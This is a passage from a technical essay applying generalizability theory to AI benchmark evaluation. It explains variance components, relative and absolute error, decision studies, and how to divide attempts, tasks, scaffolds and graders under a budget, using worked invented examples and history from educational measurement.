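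The same two readings apply here. When ρ is 0.50, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.91 as a measure of how this grader tends to rate this answer. But those ratings provide little information about the grader's overall error rate, and the evaluator needs more answers to estimate it.

None of these calculations is possible if a developer publishes only a count of tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four flagged prompts. That gives a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the failure rate among the 1,640 responses because the developer did not report how many failed. With the number of failures for each prompt, readers could have calculated both that rate and ρ.

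### Assumptions behind the algebra

The identity assumes that tasks are a random facet. If they are fixed, as in a claim about only the four tasks in the example, the variance of the mean is W / (nk) = 0.00586. With 16 attempts at separately drawn tasks, it would be 0.0156. The design effect is therefore 1 − ρ = 0.375, and the mean of the 16 attempts is as precise as the mean of about 43 attempts at separately drawn tasks.

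With few tasks, an interval based on the effective sample size is still too narrow, because the evaluator has to estimate the between-task variance from those few tasks. In simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, Anglin found that intervals adjusted only for the design effect contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Also adjusting for the number of people raised this to 94.7%, close to the intended 95%. In the four-task example, that adjustment replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18, which reduces the effective sample size from 5.57 to 2.1.

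The algebra also requires the error variance to shrink in proportion to 1 / k. Ellis points out that the Spearman–Brown formula holds if and only if it does. It doesn't in one scenario from Raudenbush and colleagues, where each classroom is observed for seven days and a single rater gives a reliability of 0.55. The Spearman–Brown formula would predict 0.92 for ten raters, but their model gives 0.88. Extra raters reduce the error that comes from raters, but not the error from having watched the class on those seven days. To predict the reliability correctly, Raudenbush and colleagues had to estimate a separate variance for each source of error.

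## Generalizability theory: separating many sources of error, 1963 to 2001

In classical test theory, the framework that grew out of Spearman's work, an observed score is a true score plus a single error: X = T + E. A single error term can't separate multiple sources of error, such as those in the classroom ratings that Raudenbush and colleagues studied. Generalizability theory has a separate term for each source, X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, and a method for estimating the variance of each.

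Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam developed generalizability theory at the University of Illinois. According to *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003), they had largely completed its basic form in technical reports by 1961, drawing on earlier uses of the analysis of variance by Hoyt, Ebel and others. The first journal article followed in 1963. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) organised the work into a single system and extended it to sets of several scores per person. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*, is a later full treatment and the source of the NCME training slides' rules for converting one design into another.

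### From one reliability to many

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalise from an observation to a universe of observations, meaning all those that would have served the same purpose. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, give the example of a child's score on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. People interpret the score the same way whichever form of the test the child took, whoever gave it, and whatever the day, so they are generalising over forms, testers and days.

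A person's universe score, which replaces the true score, is their average score over the universe of generalization, the set of conditions that the investigator's claim covers. Unlike a true score, it depends on what the investigator wants to claim. Someone who studies how a person's weight changes from hour to hour wants to generalise over scales and observers but not over times of day. For someone who wants the person's typical weight, the hourly changes are error. The universe of generalization can be narrower than the universe of admissible observations, which is the set of conditions that the investigator would accept as valid measurements.

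Gleser and colleagues show the effect of this choice with data from two psychiatrists who rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. If the claim is about those six symptoms and generalises only over psychiatrists, the reliability of a patient's average rating is 0.490 / 0.638 = 0.77. If the claim also generalises to other symptoms of anxiety, the reliability is 0.419 / 0.638 = 0.66. The second numerator is 0.071 smaller because it excludes variation from patients who scored high on some symptoms and low on others. That variation is real information about the six symptoms but error in a claim about anxiety in general.

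Gleser and colleagues concluded that a test has many "reliabilities", one for each combination of claim and design. The older coefficients are special cases. NCME describes three, which differ in whether the test questions and the occasion are fixed or random:

| Coefficient | Questions | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest: the same test on two occasions | Fixed | Random |
| Parallel forms: different tests on two occasions | Random | Random |
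| Internal consistency, such as alpha: one test on one occasion | Random | Fixed |

The parallel-forms coefficient is almost always the lowest and internal consistency the highest. When people take a test only once, a person's good or bad day affects all their answers and looks like a real difference between people. Cronbach (2004), in notes published more than fifty years after his original paper on alpha, concluded that alpha covers only a small part of what people need to know about reliability and belongs within generalizability theory.

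### A score model for models and tasks

Suppose every model attempts every task once. The score of model m on task t is

X_mt = μ + ν_m + ν_t + ν_mt,

where μ is the mean over all models and tasks in the universe, ν_m is the model's effect, ν_t is the task's effect and ν_mt is whatever remains. If the overall mean is 0.40, a model that averages 0.55 over all tasks has an effect of +0.15, and a task on which models average 0.20 has an effect of −0.20. Those effects predict a score of 0.35 for this model on this task. If the model actually scores 0.60, the remainder is +0.25.

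The effects are uncorrelated when models and tasks are random samples, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(t) + σ²(mt).

These are the variance components for a single score. Because they are defined by random sampling, the model doesn't require normal distributions or tasks of equal difficulty.

An evaluator normally averages each model's scores over n tasks. The component for models stays the same, while the other two become σ²(t) / n and σ²(mt) / n.

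### Relative and absolute error

Absolute error is the difference between a model's average score and its universe score. It includes both the average effect of the tasks in the test and the average remainder, so its variance is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(t) / n + σ²(mt) / n.

Relative error is the corresponding difference when each score is measured from the average of all the models. If all the models attempt the same tasks, the task effects cancel, which leaves

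σ²(δ) = σ²(mt) / n.

Suppose an evaluator replaces one of 20 tasks with another on which every model scores 0.40 lower. Each model's average falls by 0.40 / 20 = 0.02, but this change cancels when models are compared, so the gaps between them stay the same. If only one model scored lower on the new task, only its average would fall, and it might drop in the ranking. This model-specific difficulty is part of ν_mt, which is why σ²(mt) appears in both errors.

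Each error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error,

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(δ)),

and the dependability coefficient, which Brennan and Michael Kane introduced in 1977, uses absolute error:

Φ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)).

Eρ² suits claims that one model is better than another, while Φ suits claims about the level of a score, for example that a model can complete 40% of the tasks of a certain kind. Φ can't be larger than Eρ², because absolute error includes everything in relative error.

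Classical test theory had no formal way to separate the two errors because parallel tests are all equally difficult, which makes the task term zero, whereas randomly sampled tests can differ in difficulty.

### An example with five models and 20 tasks

In this invented example, five models attempt the same 20 tasks once each. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. An analysis of variance, like the one for Hoyt's coefficient, gives these mean squares:

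| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Tasks | 19 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Residual | 76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The last column comes from the expected mean squares, which are the values that the mean squares would have on average over many repetitions of the study. The models' average scores vary for two reasons: the models really differ, which contributes σ²(m), and each average contains relative error, which contributes σ²(mt) / 20. The mean square for models is 20 times the variance of these averages, so its expected value is 20σ²(m) + σ²(mt). By the same reasoning, the expected mean square for tasks is 5σ²(t) + σ²(mt). The residual mean square has an expected value of σ²(mt). Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value gives

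σ²(mt) = 0.15,
σ²(m) = (0.55 − 0.15) / 20 = 0.02,
σ²(t) = (0.40 − 0.15) / 5 = 0.05.

With 20 tasks, the relative error variance is 0.15 / 20 = 0.0075, and the absolute error variance is (0.05 + 0.15) / 20 = 0.01. The coefficients are therefore

Eρ² = 0.02 / 0.0275 = 0.73,
Φ = 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67.

If the five models attempted another 20 tasks from the same universe, their two sets of average scores would correlate at about 0.73. The standard error of a model's score is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. For the difference between two models, it is √(2 × 0.0075), or about 12 points, and task difficulty doesn't contribute to it. Brennan recommends reporting error variances alongside the coefficients, which is useful here because a gap of 20 points between two of these models would still be within the range of chance, even with an Eρ² of 0.73.

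The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same Eρ². For the order of the models, the intraclass correlation of single scores leaves out task difficulty:

ρ = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mt)) = 0.02 / 0.17 = 0.118.

With k = 20, the formula gives

(20 × 0.118) / (1 + 19 × 0.118) = 0.73.

Spearman–Brown is therefore the one-facet case of generalizability theory. Estimated from a complete table like this one, Eρ² is also identical to Cronbach's alpha.

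The coefficients depend on the design as well as on the variance components. If each model attempted its own random set of 20 tasks, differences in task difficulty would no longer cancel when models are compared. Relative error would then equal absolute error, and both coefficients would be 0.67.

The coefficient also depends on the object of measurement. In the 1970s, Jean Cardinet and his colleagues pointed out that any facet can be the object, which they called the principle of symmetry. A benchmark developer who wants to know which tasks are hardest can treat tasks as the objects and the five models as the source of error. The coefficient for the tasks' average scores is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 / 5) = 0.63.

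### Adding graders

If several graders score every attempt, the model has seven effects instead of three:

X_mtg = μ + ν_m + ν_t + ν_g + ν_mt + ν_mg + ν_tg + ν_mtg.

Of the new terms, ν_g covers a grader who is strict with every model, ν_tg covers one who is strict on certain tasks, whichever model attempts them, and ν_mg covers one who prefers a particular model's style of answer. Of these three, only ν_mg can change the models' order. Any remaining disagreement is in ν_mtg.

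Brennan gives an invented example of a writing test with three essay questions and two raters. The table replaces his students with models, his essay questions with tasks and his raters with graders.

| Component | Variance for a single score | Variance after averaging | Part of relative error? | Part of absolute error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.25 | 0.25 | No | No |
| Task | 0.06 | 0.06 / 3 = 0.02 | No | Yes |
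| Grader | 0.02 | 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Model × task | 0.15 | 0.15 / 3 = 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Model × grader | 0.04 | 0.04 / 2 = 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Task × grader | 0.00 | 0.00 / 6 = 0.00 | No | Yes |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.12 / 6 = 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

Relative error includes only sources of error that involve the model. The relative error variance is 0.09 and the absolute error variance is 0.12, so Eρ² = 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74 and Φ = 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68.

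If the claim covers only these three tasks, tasks become a fixed facet. Task difficulty is then no longer a source of error, and the model-by-task component counts as a real difference between models, which raises the universe-score variance to 0.30. Narrowing the claim in this way raises Eρ² to 0.88 and Φ to 0.86 without any improvement in the test.

Dividing the error also shows where it comes from. Shavelson and Webb's 1981 review, also called *Generalizability Theory*, describes a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. With one interviewer and one rater, the relative error variance was 3.67, so the coefficient was only 0.33. Half of that error arose because interviewers drew different information from the same survivor, and only 7% because raters scored particular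 survivors differently. With only an overall figure for unreliability, the researchers might have retrained the raters, which would have made little difference.

This analysis requires at least two levels of every facet. If a test has only one grader, that grader's preference for certain models looks like a real difference between the models. Brennan calls this the "problem of one". In his example, an analysis of data from a single grader would combine the model and model-by-grader components into a single value of 0.29. With three tasks, the apparent Eρ² would be 0.29 / 0.38 = 0.76, but the correct value for a claim that extends to other graders is 0.25 / 0.38 = 0.66.

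### Why attempts need repeating

The same problem arises when each model attempts each task only once, as in the example with five models and 20 tasks. The residual of 0.15 in that example combines the interaction of model and task, σ²(mt), with the random variation between attempts, σ²(e), and the two can't be separated using single attempts.

Here are two possible ways of dividing the 0.15:

| | Mostly interaction | Mostly attempt noise |
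|---|---|---|
| Interaction, σ²(mt) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Attempt noise, σ²(e) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Eρ² for a claim about all such tasks | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Eρ² for a claim about these 20 tasks | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The evaluator doesn't need to separate the two components to calculate Eρ² for a claim about all such tasks, because both are error. If the claim is about only these 20 tasks, however, the interaction is a real difference between models. Its share of the averages, 0.12 / 20 or 0.03 / 20, moves from the error to the universe-score variance, and the coefficient could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1, depending on the split between interaction and attempt noise. The split also determines how much repeated attempts would help, because they reduce only the attempt noise.

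A second attempt at every task separates the two components. Two attempts by the same model at the same task can differ only because of attempt noise, so half the squared difference between their scores, averaged over all pairs, estimates σ²(e). If scores are pass or fail, this equals half the proportion of pairs in which one attempt passed and the other failed. An attempt noise of 0.03 means that the two attempts differ in 6% of pairs, and 0.12 means that they differ in 24%.

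The expected mean square for the interaction is now σ²(e) + 2σ²(mt). If the interaction mean square is 0.27 and σ²(e) is 0.03, then σ²(mt) is (0.27 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.12.

Adding graders does not substitute for adding attempts, because graders who score the same attempt all see the same lucky or unlucky result. The noise from that attempt then becomes part of the model-by-task component, where it looks like a stable strength or weakness of the model on that task.

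### Methods of estimation

Setting mean squares equal to their expected values is simple, but it can produce negative variances, which are impossible. In the anxiety study, Gleser and colleagues estimated the variance due to one psychiatrist's being stricter than the other as

(1.000 − 1.773 − 0.867 + 0.621) / 72 = −0.014.

The mean square for psychiatrists was small, and the calculation subtracts the mean squares of two interactions from it. Gleser and colleagues concluded that the real variance was zero or slightly positive.

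The usual remedy, which Shavelson and Webb quote from the 1972 book, is to replace a negative estimate with zero and use the zero in later calculations. This biases the estimates. If a component is really zero, its estimates fall on both sides of zero by chance, so replacing only the negative ones makes the average too high. A negative estimate can also mean that the score model is wrong, in which case replacing it with zero hides the problem.

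Most evaluators now leave the calculation to software. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variances that make the observed data most probable, adjusting for the fact that the overall mean is also estimated. In the simplest case, a single group of n scores, ordinary maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n, while REML divides it by n − 1. NCME demonstrates the method with the program lme4, on a test in which 36 people answered 30 questions. REML doesn't produce negative variances, and it can handle tables with missing scores, for which the sums of squares no longer add up neatly. When the table is complete and the mean squares give no negative estimates, REML gives the same results, so it would also give 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15 in the five-model example.

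Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a component is before the data come in. The prior rules out negative variances, and the result is a range of plausible values for each component. With few levels, the results depend heavily on the method. Shavelson and Webb describe a 1977 proposal by Leslie Fyans, who used a prior intended to add little information and took the most probable combination of values as the estimate. This means dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom plus two. In the five-model example, the usual mean square for models is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55, while Fyans's version is 2.2 / 6 = 0.37. This lowers the component for models from 0.020 to 0.011, and Eρ² from 0.73 to 0.60. The most probable value of a right-skewed distribution is lower than its average, so 0.60 isn't necessarily the better estimate. With more models,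 the two methods would have agreed more closely.

### Few models, few graders

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. If the effects are normally distributed, the variance of a mean square is about 2 × (mean square)² / degrees of freedom. Applied to the five-model example, this gives the following standard errors:

| Component | Estimate | Standard error |
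|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Tasks | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Residual | 0.150 | 0.024 |

The estimate of the residual component is fairly precise because it has 76 degrees of freedom. The component for models has only four, and its standard error is almost as large as the estimate. Both coefficients have that component as their numerator, so they are imprecise too. Under the same assumption, the ratio of the true value of 1 − Eρ² to its estimate follows an F distribution with 4 and 76 degrees of freedom. The estimate of Eρ² is 0.73, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.97. Data from five models on twenty tasks therefore can't distinguish a poor test from an excellent one.

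There are often even fewer graders. Suppose an evaluator could observe the effects of k independent graders without any other noise. If the effects are normally distributed with true variance σ², and their sample variance is s², then (k − 1)s² / σ² follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three graders, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.378, so the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 2 / 7.378 = 0.27 to 2 / 0.0506 = 39.5 times the estimate s².

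| Number of levels | 95% interval for the variance, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.44 to 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 |

The upper limit for three graders is so high because three graders can easily agree by chance, even if graders in general differ a lot. If the estimated standard deviation between graders is two percentage points, the true value could be anywhere from 1.0 to 12.6 points. A small estimate from three graders therefore doesn't show that the choice of grader hardly matters. Real estimates are even less precise, because the evaluator also has to separate the graders' effects from other noise. Adding tasks reduces that noise but doesn't change the number of graders.

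Simulations gave similar results. Shavelson and Webb report that Philip Smith tested several two-facet designs in 1978, with 25 to 100 people and two, four or eight levels of each facet. He found that stable estimates of the facets' components required at least eight levels of each facet. Estimates of the component for people had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations in total. In other simulations, negative estimates were common when a facet had about five levels.

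Smith suggested running several small studies, each with many levels of one or two facets, instead of one large study that crosses all the facets. Shavelson and Webb doubted that the results would fit together, since each small study holds some conditions constant and so covers a narrower universe. Their objection is serious for AI evaluation because a study of many graders on a single benchmark can estimate how much graders differ on that benchmark, but not whether they would differ as much on another.

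More levels help only if they represent the universe the claim is about. In 1965, the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected to treating test questions as a random sample, because experts choose questions deliberately and nobody could list the population they supposedly come from. She concluded that every facet is fixed. Shavelson and Webb reply that random sampling isn't necessary if the conditions in the study are exchangeable with those outside it. This is a reasonable defence of a benchmark whose developers wrote 500 tasks to one specification and published 100 of them, chosen at random. It is much weaker for three graders built on the same language model if the claim is about graders in general.

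## Decision studies: choosing what to sample more of

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates variance components from one set of data. In a decision study, or D-study, the evaluator uses those components to predict how precise other designs would be before running any of them.

The predicted variance of a mean score is the sum of the variance components, each divided by the number of different conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the mean averages over. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the task component is divided by 50, the scaffold component by 2 and the task-by-scaffold component by 100, since there are 100 pairs of task and scaffold. The residual is divided by the number of runs.

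Adding conditions to one facet therefore shrinks the components that involve that facet, and also the residual if it means more runs. The other components don't change, so the variance can't fall below their total.

### Seven components and six designs

Suppose an evaluator wants one model's mean pass rate over all tasks of a certain kind, whichever reasonable scaffold, prompt and grader someone uses. An invented G-study has given these components for a single pass/fail score:

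| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 0.100 |
| Task × scaffold | 0.030 |
| Scaffold | 0.004 |
| Prompt | 0.001 |
| Grader | 0.002 |
| Task × grader | 0.008 |
| Residual (variation between attempts) | 0.065 |

The seven variance components add up to 0.21, the variance of pass/fail scores when the pass rate is 30%. All seven count as error, because the claim is about the level of one model's score. For simplicity, the interactions missing from the table are set to zero.

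The base design has 50 tasks, five attempts at each, and one scaffold, one prompt and one grader. The variance of the mean is

0.100 / 50 + 0.030 / 50 + 0.004 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.008 / 50 + 0.065 / 250 = 0.01002,

so the standard error is 0.100, or 10 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the 250 runs as independent would have reported √(0.21 / 250) = 0.029.

The next table compares this design with five alternatives. It gives each contribution to the variance in units of 0.00001.

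| | Base | 10 attempts | 100 tasks | 2 scaffolds, 5 attempts in each | 5 scaffolds, 1 attempt in each | 2 graders for every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Task | 200 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Task × scaffold | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| Scaffold | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 400 |
| Prompt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grader | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
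| Task × grader | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Residual | 26 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 26 |
| Sum | 1,002 | 989 | 851 | 759 | 634 | 894 |
| Standard error | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

The best design in the table runs the five attempts at each task in five different scaffolds, which requires no extra runs. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the number of runs but barely helps, and doubling the number of tasks helps only a little more.

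The scaffold component makes up 2% of the variance of a single score in the first table, but 40% of the variance of the mean, because the base design divides the task component by 50 and the scaffold component by only one. With unlimited attempts, the standard error of the base design would still be 0.099. With unlimited tasks, it would be 0.084, because the scaffold, prompt and grader components would still contribute a variance of 0.007.

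A second grader who scores the same runs halves the grader and task-by-grader terms but does not change the residual. If five graders instead each score the runs for ten of the tasks, the grader component is divided by five and the standard error falls to 0.092, with no more verdicts than in the base design. NCME gives a similar calculation for Brennan's writing test with three tasks and two raters. Giving each task its own pair of raters keeps six ratings per person but reduces the absolute error variance from 0.12 to 0.10.

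The same method works for several facets at once. Suppose the evaluator pairs each of the five scaffolds with a different prompt and also divides the tasks among five graders. The sum falls to 394 and the standard error to 0.063, still with 250 runs and 250 verdicts. The evaluator couldn't tell from those data whether a difference came from a scaffold or from its prompt, but this is acceptable if an earlier G-study has already estimated the components. The main difficulty is setting up five scaffolds and five graders that work properly.

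All these predictions depend on how accurately the components were estimated. If the scaffold component of 0.004 came from a study of only five scaffolds, its 95% interval would run from about 0.0014 to 0.033, even without any other noise. The standard error of the base design could then range from 0.086 to 0.198, even if the other six components were known exactly. The recommendation to vary the scaffold is less sensitive to this uncertainty than the predicted standard error is. Even if the scaffold component were only about 0.0014, five scaffolds with one attempt each would be more precise than 100 tasks in one scaffold, and would need half the runs.

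### A smaller error for a narrower claim

If the evaluator treats the scaffold, prompt and grader as fixed, their three components drop out of the error. The base design then has a variance of

0.100 / 50 + 0.030 / 50 + 0.008 / 50 + 0.065 / 250 = 0.00302

and a standard error of 0.055. The two task interactions remain because the 50 tasks in the test may happen to suit this scaffold or this grader better than other tasks of the same kind would.

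The smaller standard error, 0.055, applies to this model's performance on such tasks with this scaffold, prompt and grader. That is enough for a company about to deploy exactly that system. But if another laboratory tests the same model in its own scaffold and gets a score 15 points higher, we can't use this standard error to judge whether the gap is surprising, because it leaves out the differences between scaffolds.

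The narrower claim also changes what to sample more of. Doubling the number of tasks reduces the standard error from 0.055 to 0.039, but running more scaffolds would not reduce it, because the claim is about only one of them. If the claim covers only the 50 tasks in the test, only the residual contributes error, and the standard error is 0.016. The same 250 runs therefore give a standard error of 1.6, 5.5 or 10 points, depending on the claim.

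### How many attempts per task

The comparison so far has counted runs, but a new task can cost much more than a run. Someone has to write the task, build its environment and check that a correct solution passes. Let c_task be the cost of adding a task and c_attempt the cost of one attempt. A test with n tasks and k attempts at each then costs

C = n × (c_task + k × c_attempt).

The variance of the mean is (B + W / k) / n, where B is the between-task variance and W the within-task variance. The scaffold, prompt and grader components don't depend on n or k, so they don't affect the choice between tasks and attempts. Multiplying the variance by the cost removes n:

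variance × C = (B + W / k) × (c_task + k × c_attempt)
= B c_task + W c_attempt + k B c_attempt + W c_task / k.

Only the last two terms depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when k² = (c_task / c_attempt) × (W / B). Since W / B = (1 − ρ) / ρ, the best number of attempts per task is

k* = √((c_task / c_attempt) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

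If a new task costs as much as 25 attempts and ρ is 0.5, k* is √25 = 5. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a larger budget should go toward more tasks, each with the same number of attempts.

Here is what a budget equal to the cost of 3,000 attempts would buy for a model with a mean pass rate of 50%:

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 4.66 points |
| 2 | 111 | 4.11 points |
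| 3 | 107 | 3.95 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.87 points |
| 10 | 85 | 4.02 points |
| 25 | 60 | 4.65 points |

Three to ten attempts give a result within 4% of the best, so a rough guess at ρ and the costs is enough.

The cost ratio varies widely between evaluations. Stanford AIMS Lab treats items as cheap, at the price of an API call, and human raters as expensive, which is reasonable when the questions already exist. In the formula, c_task is then close to zero and k* falls below one, so the evaluator should run as many different tasks as possible once each, and repeat tasks only when there are no new ones left.

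For a comparison of two models on the same tasks, B and W should describe the difference between the models' scores on each task. Taking the difference cancels much of the variation in task difficulty, so extra attempts become more useful. Suppose both models have B = W = 0.125 and their pass probabilities on the tasks correlate at 0.8. The between-task variance of the difference is 2 × 0.125 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05, and the within-task variance is 0.25. Both models have to run, so each round of attempts costs twice as much and the cost ratio falls to 12.5. The best number of attempts is √(12.5 × 0.25 / 0.05) ≈ 8 per model, up from 5.

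This is an old problem in survey sampling. Sanders (1991), in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, pointed out that survey statisticians use the same kind of cost function for two-stage samples, and borrowed a shortcut that Alan Stuart had applied to surveys in 1954. The shortcut, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, also gives the lowest possible value of variance × cost, which is

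(√(B c_task) + √(W c_attempt))².

With B and W both at 0.125 and a cost ratio of 25, the minimum product of cost and variance is 4.5, with cost measured in attempts. A standard error of 3 percentage points is a variance of 0.0009, so it costs at least as much as 4.5 / 0.0009 = 5,000 attempts. About 167 tasks with five attempts each would achieve it at roughly that cost.

### Two facets and a budget

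The formula for k* applies to attempts, which are nested in tasks. Raters are usually crossed with tasks, and then both facets have an interaction with the people or models under test. For this case, J. Arthur Woodward and George Joe worked out in 1973 how best to divide a fixed number of observations per person between the two facets.

Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1988), in *Minimizing the number of observations*, go through Woodward and Joe's example, which has a person variance of 5.435, interactions of 3.421 and 1.140 between persons and the two facets, and a residual of 11.850. If the facets are essay questions and raters, the relative error variance is

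3.421 / questions + 1.140 / raters + 11.850 / (questions × raters).

With a fixed number of ratings, the last term can't change. The sum of the first two is smallest when they are equal, so the number of questions should be 3.421 / 1.140 = 3 times the number of raters. If we ignore the need for whole numbers, a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 requires at least 22.5 ratings per person, 0.90 requires at least 77, and 0.95 requires at least 267.

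With a single facet, more observations always mean higher reliability, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows. Sanders and colleagues point out that with two facets, more observations can mean lower reliability. In the example, eight questions and three raters make 24 ratings and give a coefficient of 0.81. Three questions and twelve raters make 36 ratings, but the coefficient is only 0.78.

Woodward and Joe's solution assumes that every observation costs the same and leaves out the cost of adding a question or a rater. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989), in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*, replaced the fixed number of observations with a budget. In their version, writing an essay question costs $40, recruiting a rater costs nothing, and having one rater mark everyone's answers to one question costs $80. With a budget of $3,000, the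 whole-number design with the highest coefficient, 0.834, has eight questions and four raters and costs $2,880.

The best mix of questions and raters can change greatly with prices. Sanders also considered a case in which each rater costs $80 to recruit but marking is free. The same $3,000 then pays for 41 questions and 17 raters, and the coefficient rises to 0.97. Language-model graders are closer to this case, since an extra verdict often costs little compared with building and checking the grader.

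George Marcoulides and Zvi Goldstein published a method for designs with limited resources in 1990. Their later paper, *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints*, extends it to designs with three facets and to tests that produce several scores. The paper uses a study in which 100 people answered ten questions about brand loyalty on three occasions. The answers varied much more between occasions than between questions, so adding occasions improves reliability more than adding questions does in this study. Ten questions on one occasion give a coefficient of 0.84, while five questions on three occasions give 0.91.

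Marcoulides (1993) added the number of people to the problem in *Maximizing Power in Generalizability Studies Under Budget Constraints*, because a study of group differences also needs enough people to detect them. Li's *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory* reports that formulas for complicated designs are still incomplete. This gap hardly matters for most AI evaluations, because a short program can calculate the cost and standard error of every affordable design and pick the best.

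### Tasks and raters in human performance tests

Around 1990, several American states began replacing some multiple-choice questions in school tests with practical tasks, such as building a circuit or identifying a rock. The main technical worry was that the people rating the results would disagree. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, checked this with data from three school assessments and two military ones. In each, everyone attempted the same tasks, and two or three raters scored each performance.

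| Data | People | Tasks | Raters | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 50 | 2 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 3 | 2 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California state science test | 120 | 5 | 3 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 11 | 2 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 35 | 2 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

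Raters contributed zero or negligible variance, whether through overall strictness, favouring particular people or being strict on particular tasks. But someone who did well on one task often did badly on the next. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough, but that a reliable score requires many tasks. At 15 minutes per task, they estimated that the California test would need about two and a half hours per pupil.

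Some of the D-study results are more secure than others. The figure of 23 tasks for the science experiments was extrapolated from two tasks, whereas the Marines actually performed 35. Two raters are also too few to show how much raters in general differ in strictness. The result for raters is more convincing because it recurred in five data sets with different raters, but all the raters had training or detailed scoring rules. Military examiners, for instance, marked each step of a task as right or wrong.

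The Marine Corps row also shows that a tiny component can matter once the others have shrunk. With a coefficient of 0.12 for one task, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that 29 tasks are enough to reach 0.80, six fewer than the published figure. A person-by-rater component of 0.5% of the variance that affects the ranking would explain the gap, because adding tasks doesn't reduce that component when there is only one rater.

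Shavelson and colleagues ran a separate analysis of the California test with schools as the object of measurement, using eight pupils from each of 15 schools. Differences between schools made up only 7% of the variance, compared with 22% for differences between pupils within a school and 41% for differences in which tasks those pupils found hard. In the D-study, ranking schools with a coefficient of about 0.80 required either 100 pupils per school and five tasks, or 25 pupils per school and ten tasks, which is half as many performances.

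The first plan has a coefficient of 0.78, calculated from the published components. The coefficient would rise to 0.79 with a second rater, 0.83 with twice as many tasks, or 0.84 with twice as many pupils. The requirement rises to 50 pupils and 15 tasks if the goal is to estimate a school's level of achievement rather than its rank, because the difficulty of the tasks then counts as error too.

Supporters of the new tests objected that the tasks were too different from one another and the subject too broadly defined. Shavelson and colleagues replied that more similar tasks would be less representative of the subject. Greater similarity might not have helped much anyway, because pupils' results varied considerably even within a single task. That task asked them to work out what was inside six sealed boxes by connecting them to batteries and bulbs, and their results differed from box to box.

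Adding tasks would not have removed the differences between test formats. In another part of the research, 186 pupils did two science tasks in four formats: hands-on work with an observer, hands-on work scored from the pupil's notebook, a computer simulation and short written questions. The average score out of six was 3.90 in the simulation and 1.85 on the short questions. The average correlation between two randomly chosen formats was only 0.42. A long enough test of only short questions would have given a precise average, but its results would not have generalized to practical work.

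Pupils usually do each task only once, which complicates the main finding because a large person-by-task component may partly reflect how they happened to perform that day. Cronbach and others made this criticism in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, takes it up.

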